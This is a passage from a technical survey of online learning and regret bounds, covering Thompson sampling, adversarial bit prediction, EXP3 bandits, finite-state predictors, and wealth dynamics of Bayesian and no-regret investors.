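A learner can also get its randomness from its own uncertainty. In Thompson sampling, the learner draws one model from its posterior in each round and acts as if that model were true. For example, Kasy's rule for guessing bits draws a value for the chance of a 1 and guesses 1 if the value is above one half. With a uniform prior, the posterior's standard deviation near one half is 1/(2√(t + 3)) after t outcomes, which is almost exactly the half-width of the band that Feder and colleagues chose. The learner therefore randomises in about the same situations, without anyone designing the band.

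An adversary picks the bits here, so the learner's prior does not describe a real coin. In *Thompson Sampling for Adversarial Bit Prediction*, Lewi, Kaplan and Mansour (2019) find exactly which sequences are worst for this learner. Their proof swaps neighbouring outcomes, which leaves the number of 1s unchanged. Each constant guess therefore loses as much as before, and only the learner's loss in those two rounds can change. If 1s are ahead and the next two outcomes are 1 and then 0, putting the 0 first increases the learner's expected loss. Repeating such swaps leads to a sequence that no swap can make worse. It consists of pairs, each either 01 or 10, until the less common outcome runs out, and then only the more common outcome.

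The regret on these sequences grows as the square root of the number of times the rarer outcome occurs. For 10,000 rounds, the worst such sequence is roughly 4,870 pairs followed by 265 identical outcomes, with a regret of about 79. About half of that regret comes from the final run. The counts are equal when the run begins, so the learner still guesses each outcome with probability near one half, while one of the constant guesses is always right.

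For given numbers of 0s and 1s, static regret is lowest when every instance of the more common outcome comes before the rarer one. Lewi and colleagues show that the regret is then at most 1. It can also be negative, as on 5,000 1s followed by 5,000 0s, where it is about −38 because the learner sometimes guesses 0 shortly before the counts become level. But the learner almost entirely fails to follow the change, making about 4,960 mistakes, while a comparator that switches once makes none.

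The method adapts easily to unequal losses. If a false alarm has loss q and a missed 1 has loss 1 − q, the learner guesses 1 when its draw is above q, and the regret is at most of order √(q(1 − q)T). When a missed 1 has four times the loss of a false alarm, q is 0.2. The adversary then holds the learner at its new point of indecision by playing about four 0s for every 1.

These guarantees depend on a prior that covers the whole range of biases. A prior that allowed only biases above one half would make the learner guess 1 in every round, whatever it saw, so it would guess wrong every time in a run of 0s. The modified learner uses Thompson sampling to remove the flip and a uniform prior to avoid fixing the parameter.

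### A prior over what is still to come

In *An Adversarial Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Full-information Online Learning*, Terenin and Negrea (2025) put the prior on the adversary's future actions. In each round, the learner simulates the rest of the game from this prior, adds the simulated results to the real ones so far, and follows the expert with the best total. It therefore picks each expert with the probability that this expert will turn out best. They started from Gravin, Peres and Sivan's finding that the optimal learner for three experts has this form in a version of the game with no fixed end.

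When the two constant guesses are always 0 and always 1, the learner can simulate each remaining outcome as a fair coin toss and guess whichever outcome has the majority in the completed sequence. Suppose it has seen four 1s and two 0s. If the game lasts nine rounds, the 1s win if at least one of the three simulated tosses is a 1, so the learner guesses 1 with probability 7/8. If the game lasts 99 rounds, the same lead gives a probability of only 0.58. The learner becomes more decisive near the end, so the adversary gains less from a late run.

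Terenin and Negrea split the regret into two parts. The prior regret is what the learner would expect to incur if the prior were true, and the excess regret is the rest, which comes from the difference between the real adversary and the simulated one. With the coin-tossing prior, the learner's expected regret over any odd number of rounds is the same on every sequence. Over 9,999 rounds it is 39.9, which equals the prior regret, so the excess regret is zero. As noted earlier, no learner can guarantee less with two experts.

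The coin is a good prior because it gives every guess the same expected loss in the next round, whatever has happened so far. Terenin and Negrea call such a prior equalizing. If an adversary draws outcomes from it and obeys the rules of the game, the expected regret is a lower bound on every learner's worst-case regret, as with the coin flips earlier. Terenin and Negrea propose choosing a prior that makes this bound as high as possible, then showing that the excess is of no larger order than the bound. Planning against this pessimistic prior thus gives the learner a good strategy, even if the real outcomes are not random.

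For N experts with rewards between −1 and 1, the paper's learner simulates each future reward as an independent normal variable with standard deviation σ. The prior regret is then at most σ√(2T ln N) and the excess at most (2/σ)√(2T ln N). The paper gives the total as 2√(T ln N), but adding these two bounds at the best value, σ = √2, gives 4√(T ln N). Both totals grow at the same rate as the bound for exponential weights. Rescaled to losses between 0 and 1, the larger total is 303 for ten experts and 10,000 rounds, compared with 107 for exponential weights at its best fixed learning rate.

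The approach is more useful when there are too many experts to keep a weight for each. If each expert is a number between 0 and 1, a round's rewards form a curve over that interval, and the learner can simulate future curves from a Gaussian process. For curves with values between −β and β and slope at most λ, Terenin and Negrea prove a regret of order β√(T ln(1 + λ)) when β is at least 1. They expect, but do not prove, that no method can improve on this rate. In each round the learner must find the highest point of one random curve, and practical software for this already exists.

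We can also use the HMM from the running example as the prior over future outcomes. The learner runs the same filter, simulates the remaining outcomes from the HMM, and guesses the majority outcome of the completed sequence. On 10,000 alternating outcomes, it makes only about 70 more mistakes than a constant guess, instead of 5,000 more. This is because the latest outcome shifts the simulated total by only a few units, while the random spread of that total grows as the square root of the number of rounds left. But the learner now looks for the best constant guess over the whole game rather than the most likely next outcome. If the HMM is true, the learner is right only about half the time and loses nearly all the benefit of having a good model.

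### Making a distribution low-regret

Mohri and colleagues try to keep that benefit. They start from any model that forecasts the next symbol in a sequence and look for the smallest change that protects a learner who acts on it. Their learner uses the noisy response described earlier, which is random only when the choices look almost equally good. A model, or the distribution over sequences that it defines, is low-regret if this response's average regret goes to zero on every outcome sequence. The urn forecaster meets this definition, but the running example does not.

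Their repair runs the original model and monitors it:

1. After every round, compute the average regret so far of the noisy response to the original model, and of the noisy response to the urn on the same outcomes.
2. Keep using the original model as long as its average regret after s rounds exceeds the urn's by less than (ln |A|)/√T + √(8(1 + α)(ln T)/s), where |A| is the number of available choices and α > 0 sets how cautious the test is.
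3. Once the difference reaches that threshold, switch to the urn for the rest of the game.

The worst-case average regret is then of order (ln(|A|T) + √((1 + α) ln T))/√T. (The printed theorem omits the division by √T from the second term, but the proof includes it.) The repaired distribution is also close to the original. The total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of sequences, is at most |A|T^(−α). For two choices, 10,000 rounds and α = 1, this bound is 0.0002. For a fixed α the bound shrinks only as a power of T, although the paper's abstract calls the two distributions exponentially close.

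The distance is small because the repair rarely changes anything when the original model is true. Both regrets use the same best fixed choice, so they differ only by the difference between the two learners' average losses. If the original model generates the outcomes, no learner can expect to lose less than one that best responds to it, and the noise in the response adds at most (ln |A|)/√T per round. The urn learner can therefore get far enough ahead to trigger the switch only by luck, which is very unlikely by Azuma's inequality.

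On the alternating sequence, with α = 1 and T = 10,000, the repaired learner from the running example would switch after about 780 rounds. It is wrong in nearly all of those rounds and about half the time afterwards, so it makes about 5,420 mistakes instead of 10,000. The learner only has to detect that a simple alternative has been doing much better, without a better prior or a correct account of what went wrong.

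The switch is permanent, though, so a model that fails during one unusual period is never used again, even if it would be right from then on. After the switch, the learner's regret guarantee also holds only against fixed choices.

We can apply the test only if we know the losses of the decision. For binary outcomes, Mohri and colleagues also give a version for a forecaster who does not know how others will use its forecasts. With two outcomes, anyone using a forecast changes their action only when it crosses certain thresholds, so the forecaster monitors its regret at each threshold in a fine grid and switches to the urn if the regret at any of them becomes too large.

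### Why a short memory prevents the repair

The monitoring requires a record of the whole game, but many neural networks can base each prediction only on a context window, a fixed number L of recent symbols. Mohri and colleagues prove that when L is half the length of the game, some models with such a window have no nearby low-regret version with the same window. Every version with that window either lies more than 1/24 from the original in total variation distance or has an average regret above 1/24 on some sequence.

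A two-symbol window illustrates the proof. Suppose the original model repeats the cycle 0, 0, 1, 1, so that it predicts 1 after 00 or 01 and 0 after 11 or 10. A rival model predicts the opposite after every pair, so it produces all 0s, all 1s or strict alternation, depending on the first two symbols. If each model starts with a random pair, all four pairs are equally likely in every later window under both models, so a window gives no evidence about which model produced it. A learner that follows the original is always wrong when the rival generates the sequence, and a learner that hedges between the two no longer resembles the original. A learner with the full past would soon identify the right model. For longer windows, the proof uses de Bruijn sequences, which are cycles that contain every string of length L exactly once.

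The repair becomes possible again if the repaired model has a longer window than the original. With Δ extra symbols, it can run the monitored version from each of Δ recent starting points and average the responses. The distance from the original is then at most Δ^(−α), and the average regret shrinks roughly as 1/√Δ, ignoring logarithmic factors. However, the constants are large. With 10,000 rounds, α = 1 and Δ = 1,000, the bound on average regret is 0.47, barely better than the 0.5 that tossing a coin guarantees.

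### The transformer experiments

A transformer can do the monitoring itself, because its attention layers can compute the averages over earlier symbols that the urn forecast and the two regrets require. Mohri and colleagues show that four extra layers can approximate the repair, provided the original transformer predicts its own distribution exactly. Training may not produce this implementation, so they also trained three small transformers, each with three layers, for 500 steps on binary sequences of 1,024 symbols.

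The original model is the transformer described earlier, which learned from sequences whose 1s become more common halfway through. The urn model learned from sequences that the urn process generated. The repaired model learned from the original data and from parts of urn sequences. There were as many candidate urn sequences as original sequences, but a candidate was used only if the original model's average regret on it exceeded 1.5/√t after some round t, and the repaired model trained only on the part after that round. This training taught the repaired model how to continue a sequence on which the original had high regret, without giving it a reason to expect such a sequence.

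They tested the original, repaired and urn models on eight random sources, with 128 sequences from each. The sources were the training pattern, the same pattern with its halves reversed, two coins with fixed biases of 1/3 and 2/3, and four coins whose bias rose and fell periodically. The repaired model and the urn model had vanishing regret on all eight. On the training pattern, the repaired model also kept the original's average regret of about −0.16, so it still exploited the change halfway through.

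The measured distances from the original model are much less flattering than the theorem.

| Model compared with the original | Distance over whole sequences | Average distance per symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Same training data, different random seed | 0.42 | 0.016 |
| Repaired model | 0.76 | 0.020 |
| Urn model | 1.00 | 0.153 |

The whole-sequence distance is a strict measure because small differences add up over 1,024 symbols, and even two copies trained on the same data are 0.42 apart. Measured symbol by symbol, the repaired model is nearly as close to the original as the second copy is. This is good evidence that a small transformer can learn when to switch. But none of the eight sources is an adversary that reacts to the trained model or searches for its weaknesses, so the experiments do not test whether the trained network has low regret on every sequence. The theorem covers only the exact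 procedure.

### Letting memory grow

The urn keeps only two counts, so a learner that falls back on it cannot even detect that the outcomes alternate. To compete with patterns of any fixed complexity, a learner needs more memory as the game goes on. Feder and colleagues measure complexity by the number of states, S, in a finite-state machine. The machine updates its state by a fixed rule after each outcome and makes a fixed guess in each state. The comparator is the best S-state machine for the sequence, chosen after the whole sequence is known.

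A Markov predictor of order k is a special case whose state is simply the last k outcomes. Feder and colleagues prove that, on every sequence, the best Markov predictor of order k makes at most

√(ln S / (2(k + 1)))

more mistakes per round than the best S-state machine, apart from a convention about the first few rounds. The bound goes to zero as k grows, however cleverly the machine uses its states. The proof has three steps.

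1. Suppose a forecaster knows the last j outcomes and also the state the machine was in just before them. It can work out the machine's present state, so it can guess at least as well as the machine.
2. Knowing the old state reduces the forecaster's log loss by some amount for each j. Added up over j = 0, 1, …, k, these reductions equal the information that a state carries about the next k + 1 outcomes, which is at most ln S nats. For some j the reduction is therefore at most ln S/(k + 1).
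3. By Pinsker's inequality, a reduction of d nats per round can save at most √(d/2) mistakes per round. A Markov predictor of order j is thus within the bound, and one of order k does at least as well because it sees everything that the other sees.

To compete with the best Markov predictor of order k, the learner keeps a separate pair of counts for each of the 2ᵏ strings of k outcomes and applies the narrowing-band rule to each pair. Its total regret is at most √(2ᵏ(T + 2ᵏ)) + 2ᵏ/2. Over 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 202 for order 2, 583 for order 5 and 3,872 for order 10, so the learner must raise the order slowly. Feder and colleagues keep the order at k for a number of rounds that grows faster than 2ᵏ, so it grows only logarithmically with T. For any fixed S, the average regret relative to the best S-state machine then goes to zero on every sequence.

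This method overcomes the limitation of a fixed number of states. On the sequence 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, …, which no two-state HMM can forecast with certainty, a learner of order 2 makes about three mistakes in total. Longer cycles need a higher order, which the learner eventually reaches. The learner also adjusts its counts and randomises near one half, so the method removes all three weaknesses of the running example.

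The guarantee holds for each S separately. The number of rounds needed to bring the average regret below a given level depends on S but not on the sequence. As with the class of all finite HMMs, no single sublinear bound can cover every value of S.

It can also be an extremely long time. For two-state machines, the bound above falls to 0.05 only at order 138, which the learner would reach after more than 10⁴¹ rounds. The bound is often far too pessimistic, as the three-outcome cycle shows, but the slow growth of the order still matters. If a sequence repeats fifty 0s and then a 1 forever, the learner needs order 50 to predict the 1s, which it reaches only after about 10¹⁵ rounds. A Bayesian with a prior over repeating cycles makes at most 62 mistakes on this sequence, but has no protection against an adversary.

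A learner could treat every ten-state machine as an expert and use exponential weights. There are about 10²⁴ such machines, counting the possible rules, guesses and starting states. Even with this many experts, 10,000 rounds provide enough evidence to keep the regret to at most 526, or 0.053 per round. The obstacle is computation, because nobody can update 10²⁴ weights.

Feder and colleagues also describe an efficient method based on the Lempel–Ziv compression algorithm. It cuts the sequence into phrases, each the shortest string that has not yet appeared as a phrase. For instance, 0010101000100 begins with the phrases 0, 01, 010 and 1. For each string that has begun a phrase, the learner counts which bits came next, so it keeps more context for strings that recur often. Its average regret relative to a Markov predictor of any fixed order shrinks slowly, as 1/√(ln T). *Universal Schemes for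 Sequential Decision from Individual Data Sequences* (Merhav and Feder, 1993) extends the result about long Markov memory from guessing bits to a broad class of sequential decisions, and to machines that randomise.

An HMM's filter can hold infinitely many beliefs about the hidden state, so an HMM is not a finite-state machine in this sense. For log loss, though, a short argument gives a similar result. We cut the sequence into blocks of k + 1 outcomes and reset the filter's belief to equal weights on all S states at the start of each block. This divides the probability of each block by at most S, so it adds at most ln S nats of loss per block, or ln S/(k + 1) per round. The altered forecaster never uses more than the last k outcomes. Averaging over the places to start the blocks shows that the best Markov forecaster of order k does at least as well, apart from the first few rounds. For two-state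 HMMs, order 13 is enough to come within 0.05 nats per round of the HMM's loss.

Weinberger, Merhav and Feder (1994) show in *Optimal Sequential Probability Assignment for Individual Sequences* that a sequential forecaster can attain their performance bound for finite-state models without knowing the right order beforehand. In *Optimal finite state universal coding of individual sequences*, Meron and Feder study the case where the forecaster itself is limited to a fixed number of states.

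## Comparing regret bounds, and what robustness costs when the model is correct

The regret bounds of the learners described so far range from a few nats to several thousand mistakes. Two bounds are comparable only if they have the same comparator class, loss, feedback (what the learner sees after choosing) and adversary, so these figures do not rank the learners.

Changing any one of these can reverse our judgment of how well a learner did. The learner who always reports 1 had no static regret but a large tracking regret on the same sequence. The Polya urn's forecasts were excellent under log loss but led to wrong guesses.

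The table gives the main bounds for N = 10 experts or options and T = 10,000 rounds. Where switches are allowed, the comparator makes k = 20 of them, and where the mean losses drift, they drift by a total of V = 1. The rates omit constants, but the averages in the last column include them.

| Comparator | Loss | Feedback | Adversary | Regret grows as | Average regret, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
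| Best fixed expert | Log | Outcome | Any sequence | ln N | 0.0002 nats |
| Best two-state HMM | Log | Outcome | Any sequence | ln T | 0.0035 nats |
| Best sequence with k switches | Log | Outcome | Any sequence | k ln(NT/k) | 0.019 nats |
| Best fixed expert | 0 to 1 | All losses | Any sequence | √(T ln N) | 0.011 |
| Best sequence with k switches | 0 to 1 | All losses | Any sequence | √(kT ln(NT/k)) | 0.098 |
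| Best expert in each round | 0 to 1 | All losses | Independent losses, drifting means | (V ln N)^(1/3) T^(2/3) | 0.12 |
| Best fixed option | 0 to 1 | Chosen loss only | Oblivious | √(NT ln N) | 0.068 |
| Best sequence with k switches | 0 to 1 | Chosen loss only | Oblivious | √(NkT ln(NT/k)) | 0.62 |
| Best option in each round | 0 to 1 | Chosen loss only | Independent losses, drifting means | (VN ln N)^(1/3) T^(2/3) | 0.40 |

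### Seeing only the chosen loss

Exponential weights must be given the loss of every expert, but a bandit learner sees only the loss of the option it chose. A doctor, for example, learns how a patient fares on the prescribed drug but not how the same patient would have fared on another.

EXP3, which Auer and colleagues published in 2002, replaces the missing losses with estimates. Xu and Zeevi (2023), in *Bayesian Design Principles for Frequentist Sequential Learning*, call it the default choice for adversarial bandits for decades. A simple version has three steps per round:

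1. Draw an option with probability equal to its share of the total weight.
2. Divide the observed loss by that probability to estimate the option's loss, and set the estimates for all other options to 0.
3. Apply the exponential-weights update to the estimates.

Suppose an option has a loss of 1 and the learner draws it with probability 0.2. The estimate is 5 when the learner draws the option and 0 otherwise, so it is correct on average. But its mean square is 5, while the square of the actual loss is 1, and estimates are noisiest for the options the learner rarely draws.

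This noise enlarges the error term in the regret proof. The estimates can exceed 1, so Hoeffding's lemma no longer gives a useful bound, but we can use the inequality e^(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2 for x ≥ 0 instead. The error per round is then at most η/2 times the mean square of the estimates, with each option weighted by its probability. An option with probability p and loss ℓ has an estimate with mean square ℓ²/p, so it contributes p × ℓ²/p = ℓ², which is at most 1. All N options together contribute at most N, so

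expected regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηNT/2, which is √(2NT ln N) at the best η.

For ten options and 10,000 rounds this is 679, compared with 107 when the learner sees every loss. The number of options now matters so much because the learner must try each one repeatedly to compare them. Detecting a difference of ε between the average losses of two options takes about 1/ε² observations of each, or about N/ε² rounds for N options. In T rounds the learner cannot reliably detect differences much smaller than about √(N/T), and a difference of that size adds up to about √(NT) over those rounds.

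The type of adversary also matters more in EXP3. With full feedback, the learner's random draws do not affect its weights, so its actual regret stays close to its expected regret. In EXP3, drawing an option with probability 0.01 and loss 1 gives a loss estimate of 100, which at the best η halves the option's weight. The bound above covers expected regret against an oblivious adversary, and the earlier argument from independent draws does not extend it to actual regret.

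Change is harder to follow with bandit feedback, and even one change leads to the √T regret that Wei and colleagues proved unavoidable. Suppose, for example, that option A always has a loss of ½, while option B has a loss of 1 that may drop to 0 at an unknown date. A learner that tries B once every n rounds loses an extra ½ each time, or T/(2n) in total. After the drop, it may take up to n rounds to notice, which adds n/2. The sum is smallest at n = √T, where it equals √T, or 100 over 10,000 rounds. With full feedback, the learner can copy whichever option did better in the previous round, so the change adds only ½ to its regret.

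Fixed share can also use EXP3's estimates, which gives a bound of √(2NTB), where B is the log-loss tracking bound. The 0.62 in the table comes from this bound. The 0.40 for drifting means comes from restarting EXP3 about every 660 rounds.

### A larger regret bound and a smaller loss

A learner's total loss is at most the comparator's loss plus the regret bound. If a larger comparator class contains much better strategies, the total can fall even though the regret bound rises.

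Suppose 10,000 outcomes come in 20 stretches of 500, which alternate between 90% 1s and 90% 0s. Always guessing 1 leads to 5,000 mistakes, and so does always guessing 0. A comparator that switches its guess at the start of each stretch to match the majority makes 1,000.

| Learner | Comparator's mistakes | Regret bound | Learner's expected mistakes, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential weights on the two constant guesses | 5,000 | 59 | 5,059 |
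| Fixed share on the same guesses, set for 20 switches | 1,000 | 851 | 1,851 |

Fixed share has a regret bound 14 times as large as that of exponential weights but makes far fewer mistakes. With a fixed learning rate, exponential weights never has a lower expected loss than its best expert, so it makes at least 5,000 mistakes no matter how tight its regret bound is.

If 90% of the outcomes were 1s throughout, the larger class would offer the learner nothing reliably better than always guessing 1. Exponential weights would make at most 1,059 mistakes on average. The bound for the same fixed-share learner would be about 1,487, because that learner keeps moving weight to the worse guess and has a learning rate suited to frequent change.

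### Insuring a correct model

Suppose the running example (the two-state HMM with switching probability 0.1) is the correct model. A learner who acts on its forecasts makes about 2,440 mistakes in 10,000 rounds. A learner who uses exponential weights on the two constant guesses makes about 5,000, so robustness appears to add more than 2,500 mistakes.

The learner can avoid most of these extra mistakes by including the HMM's prediction as a third expert. Its regret to each of the three experts is then at most √(T ln 3 / 2) ≈ 74, so on average it makes at most about 2,514 mistakes when the HMM is true and at most 5,074 on the alternating sequence, where the HMM is always wrong. Under log loss the penalty is even smaller, because a mixture that gives the HMM half its weight loses at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats more than the HMM in total.

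The average of these extra losses per round goes to zero as the number of rounds grows, but in some settings a learner's total log loss determines whether it can continue.

### Bayesian and no-regret investors

*Learning in Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) studies such a setting. In each round, one of S states is drawn independently with fixed probabilities q. Each state has one asset, which pays 1 if that state occurs and 0 otherwise. Each investor divides all its wealth among the assets. Total wealth is normalised to 1, and the price of an asset is the total amount that investors put into it.

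Suppose two investors each hold half the wealth. One puts 70% into the first asset and the other puts in 50%, so the price is 0.6. If the first state occurs, the first investor's wealth becomes 0.5 × 0.7/0.6 ≈ 0.583 and the other's falls to 0.417. The price divides both wealths, so it cancels in their ratio, which is multiplied by 0.7/0.5.

An investor's shares therefore act as probability forecasts, and wealth shares change exactly as posterior weights do in a mixture. On every sequence, the log of the wealth ratio between two investors changes by the difference in their total log losses, which equals the difference in their regrets. Easley and colleagues conclude that an investor keeps a positive share of the wealth only if its regret never exceeds any rival's by more than some constant. Matching a rival's long-run average regret, or even its order of growth, is not enough. If one investor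 has regret 2 ln T and another has regret ln T, the first investor's share of the wealth goes to zero.

A regret of order ln T may be fatal to an investor whose rivals have bounded regret. An investor who knows q has a regret of about (S − 1)/2 nats on average relative to the best fixed division in hindsight, for any large T. A Bayesian whose prior covers finitely many models, including q with weight w, loses at most ln(1/w) more, so its regret is also bounded. An investor who must estimate q from scratch has a regret that grows as ln T, and so falls behind both of them without limit.

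In this example there are two states, and q = 0.7 for the first. The table shows how many more nats each of three investors loses, on average, than an investor who knows q. Two of the three are Bayesians who give equal weight to three models. One Bayesian's prior contains the true value, 0.7, along with 0.9 and 0.3, while the other's has 0.71 instead of 0.7.

| Investor | After 10,000 rounds | After 100,000 | After 1,000,000 |
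|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian with the true model | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Krichevsky–Trofimov forecaster | 4.3 | 5.5 | 6.6 |
| Bayesian with 0.71 instead of 0.7 | 3.5 | 25 | 242 |

If both start with equal wealth, the Krichevsky–Trofimov investor typically has about 4% of the correct Bayesian's wealth after 10,000 rounds and 0.4% after a million. This ratio falls toward zero slowly, as 1/√T.

The last row shows what Easley and his co-authors mean by fragility. If the prior omits q, the Bayesian's beliefs settle on the nearest model, and it then loses a fixed amount per round on average. Its regret is therefore linear, and its share of wealth goes to zero against any investor with sublinear regret. In this example, with an error of 0.01, the Bayesian stays ahead of the Krichevsky–Trofimov investor for roughly 14,000 rounds, but by round 100,000 it has about three billionths of that investor's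 wealth.

If the nearest model is off by ε, the paper estimates that the Bayesian survives for about 1/ε² rounds against a rival with constant regret and 1/ε⁴ against one with regret √T. Against a rival with logarithmic regret, the paper gives 1/ε³, a valid but loose upper bound. Setting ln τ equal to ε²τ gives a survival time τ of order (1/ε²) ln(1/ε).

The second kind of fragility comes from noisy updating. This Bayesian has the true model in its prior, but in each round it multiplies the new evidence by 1 + η and its old log odds by 1 − η, or the reverse, with equal probability. The errors average to zero, yet its beliefs never converge. The product of the two factors is 1 − η², which is below 1, so old evidence fades. With η = 0.1, old evidence typically loses half its influence after about 140 rounds. With η = 0.01, this takes about 14,000 rounds, so the beliefs stay very close to correct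 most of the time. The theorem concerns the limit, and a small η may do little harm over any realistic period.

The paper's simulations confirm the theory, though one comparison is uneven. In it, a Bayesian with models 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3 competes against a learner with models 0.7, 0.9 and 0.3, so only the second learner has the true value, 0.7. That learner uses an upper-confidence-bound rule, which picks the option whose reward could plausibly be highest, and it holds nearly all the wealth after a million rounds. When both have the same three models, including the true one, the Bayesian wins.

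"Bayesian versus no-regret" is also a misleading label for the main contrast, because the Krichevsky–Trofimov investor is itself a Bayesian with a continuous prior. An investor who uses a short list of models does well if the list contains the truth and badly if it does not. A continuous prior is safer, but it adds a term to the regret that grows as ln T.

The state probabilities in this market never change, so the study does not directly test robustness to nonstationarity, but the relation between wealth and log loss holds on every sequence. If the states followed a two-state HMM, which has four free parameters, an investor who mixed over all such HMMs would typically incur about 2 ln T nats more log loss than one who knew the HMM. The first investor's wealth relative to the second's would therefore fall roughly as 1/T². Both would do well against investors who assumed fixed probabilities.

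### When the hidden chain is real

*Regime Switching Bandits*, by Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, studies a learner that knows the world is an HMM and how many states it has, but not its transition or reward probabilities. The hidden Markov chain sets the reward probabilities of all the options at once, and the learner's choices don't affect how the chain moves. The learner sees only the reward of the option it chose.

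The result depends on the choice of comparator. A comparator that sees the hidden state is too strong. In the running example, it guesses correctly 90% of the time, while a learner with the right HMM manages 75.6%, so even this learner, which forecasts as well as possible, has an average regret of 0.144. Min and Russo bound this kind of regret by the entropy rate of the best action, which is the amount of new uncertainty per round about which action is best. In the example, that rate stays at 0.325 nats per round.

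Zhou and colleagues instead compare the learner with the best policy that is given the HMM's parameters but not its state. This policy uses the filter to compute the probability of each state and chooses based on those probabilities. It may pick an option with a lower expected reward if the result would reveal more about the state.

Their algorithm alternates between two phases:

1. In exploration phases it picks options at random. The options and rewards it records then follow an ordinary HMM, whose parameters it estimates from correlations among three successive observations.
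2. In exploitation phases it considers all parameter values that are consistent with the data so far, takes the most favourable, and follows the best policy for them.

The regret is at most of order T^(2/3)√(ln T). Balancing two losses roughly explains the exponent. If the learner explores for n rounds, it loses an amount proportional to n. Its estimates are then off by about 1/√n, which adds a loss of about T/√n over the remaining rounds. The sum is smallest when n is of order T^(2/3). With a constant of 1, the bound would average 0.14 per round over 10,000 rounds, but the actual constant depends on the chain and may be much larger.

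A T^(2/3) regret bound is worse than EXP3's √T bound, but EXP3's regret is measured only against the best fixed option. In the running example, the filter gains 0.256 per round over a constant guess, so an algorithm that only matched the best constant guess would fall behind the filter by an amount that grows linearly with T. Methods for tracking switches do not help much either, because the hidden state changes about 1,000 times in 10,000 rounds.

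The guarantee requires the HMM to be correct, every transition to have positive probability, and the transition matrix to be invertible. Invertibility rules out the variant that switches with probability 0.5, whose successive states are independent. The method also assumes that the learner can compute the best policy for a known model, which is intractable in general.

### Reacting less to evidence

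A Bayesian with a short list of models can protect itself without a continuous prior. In *Under-reaction* (Massari, 2025), two investors have the same finite list of models and see the same data. One updates by Bayes' rule, while the other moves only a fraction α of the way from its old beliefs to the Bayesian posterior.

In Massari's example, two models give state u probabilities of 0.4 and 0.7, while the true probability is 0.5. The model with 0.4 is closer to the truth, so the Bayesian converges to it and then loses 0.020 nats per round compared with someone who knows the true probability. A suitable average of the two models would lose nothing. The under-reacting investor never settles on either model.

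Suppose both investors have nearly all their weight on 0.4. The Bayesian's small weight on 0.7 is multiplied by 0.7/0.4 = 1.75 after a u and by 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 otherwise. One u and one other outcome multiply it by 0.875, so it shrinks toward zero. For the other investor, with α = 0.2, the factors are 0.8 + 0.2 × 1.75 = 1.15 and 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. One of each multiplies the weight by 1.035, so it grows. A small weight on 0.4 also grows when nearly all the weight is on 0.7. This investor's forecasts therefore keep moving between the two models, and in Massari's simulation they are usually closer to 0.5 than 0.4 is. The Bayesian vanishes, and in this example that holds for any α below 2/3.

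On every sequence, the under-reacting investor loses at most (1/α) ln(1/w) nats more than the Bayesian, where w is the smallest prior weight. With two equally weighted models and α = 0.2, the bound is 3.5 nats, however many rounds there are, so the investor always keeps at least 1/32 of the Bayesian's wealth if they start with equal wealth. If one of the models is true, both investors learn it quickly and survive.

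The Bayesian could instead spread its prior over every probability between 0.4 and 0.7, but Massari argues that this slows learning. If one of the two original models is true, the investor with the wider prior has regret that grows as ln T, and its share of wealth goes to zero against the under-reacting investor. Massari adds that a Bayesian who gives probability 1 to its list of models has no reason to hedge against the list being wrong.

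Under-reaction helps only if a combination of the models is better than any single model. If the true probability were 0.9, for example, both investors would converge to 0.7. Under-reaction also differs from the noisy updating that ruins a Bayesian in the market study. Noisy updating shrinks old log odds, so past evidence fades even when the model is right. Massari's rule averages probabilities, and if one model is right, its weight still converges to 1.

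### Evidence of unknown quality

Che, Li and Luo (2026), in *Learning Against Nature*, also find that robust learners react less, but the resulting loss is larger. Their learner sees n signals at once about which of two states is true. Each signal points to the true state with the same probability π, which is between ½ and 1 and unknown to the learner. The learner commits to a rule for turning the signals into a belief, choosing the one with the lowest worst-case regret. Regret is the expected squared difference between this belief and that of an oracle who knows π.

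With one signal, the worst case is that π is equally likely to be ½ or 1, and the learner's belief in the state that the signal favours is ¾. With many signals, the learner would soon detect a fixed π above ½. The worst case therefore mixes useless signals with barely informative ones, for which π exceeds ½ by about 0.8/√n, where n is the number of signals. For 10,000 signals, π is about 0.508. Worst-case regret never falls to zero because the signals become less informative as n grows.

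Che and colleagues then ask how the same learner performs when π is fixed and there is no adversary. It learns the truth, but its expected squared error shrinks as e^(−C√n), where C depends on π, while the oracle's shrinks exponentially in n. They call this difference the "price of robustness".

How much this matters depends on the sample size. Suppose π is 0.6 and exactly 60% of the signals favour the true state. Under the large-sample version of the rule, the learner's belief in that state is about 0.88 after 100 signals, while the oracle's is 0.9997. After 1,000 signals, the learner gives the false state a probability of about 1 in 6,000 and the oracle gives it less than 1 in 10³⁰, but few decisions depend on that difference.

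Much of the caution comes from guarding against the worst case, not from ignorance of π. After the same 1,000 signals, a Bayesian with a uniform prior on π would give the false state a probability below one in a billion. But the model is static, with one batch of data and one report. Che and his co-authors leave sequential learning to future work, so their rate does not measure what a sequential learner gives up.

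### Low regret on easy sequences and a bound on all

Raising the fixed learning rate η makes the learner that had the HMM's guess as one of three experts rely on that guess sooner when the HMM is correct. Its expected number of extra mistakes is then roughly (ln 3)/η. With η = 0.03, which gives the best worst-case bound, that is about 40 mistakes, and the bound is 74. With η = 0.2, there are only about 6 extra mistakes, but the worst-case bound rises to 255.

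Some algorithms adjust the rate to the data. Wei and colleagues describe one, Adapt-ML-Prod, whose regret to any expert is about the square root of the sum of r², where r is the regret to that expert in a single round. Since r is at most 1 in size, the bound is never much worse than √T. It is much better when one expert clearly leads:

1. Suppose the best expert beats every other by at least Δ per round on average, and let u be the weight that the learner gives to the others. The expected regret in the round is at least Δu, while r² is at most u² and hence at most u.
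2. The expected sum of r² is therefore at most R/Δ, where R is the expected total regret.
3. If R is at most C times the square root of this sum, then R ≤ C√(R/Δ), so R ≤ C²/Δ.

The regret stays bounded, apart from slowly growing factors in C, and the learner does not have to be given Δ or the identity of the best expert. The tradeoff is a worst-case bound with larger constants than that of exponential weights with the best fixed rate.

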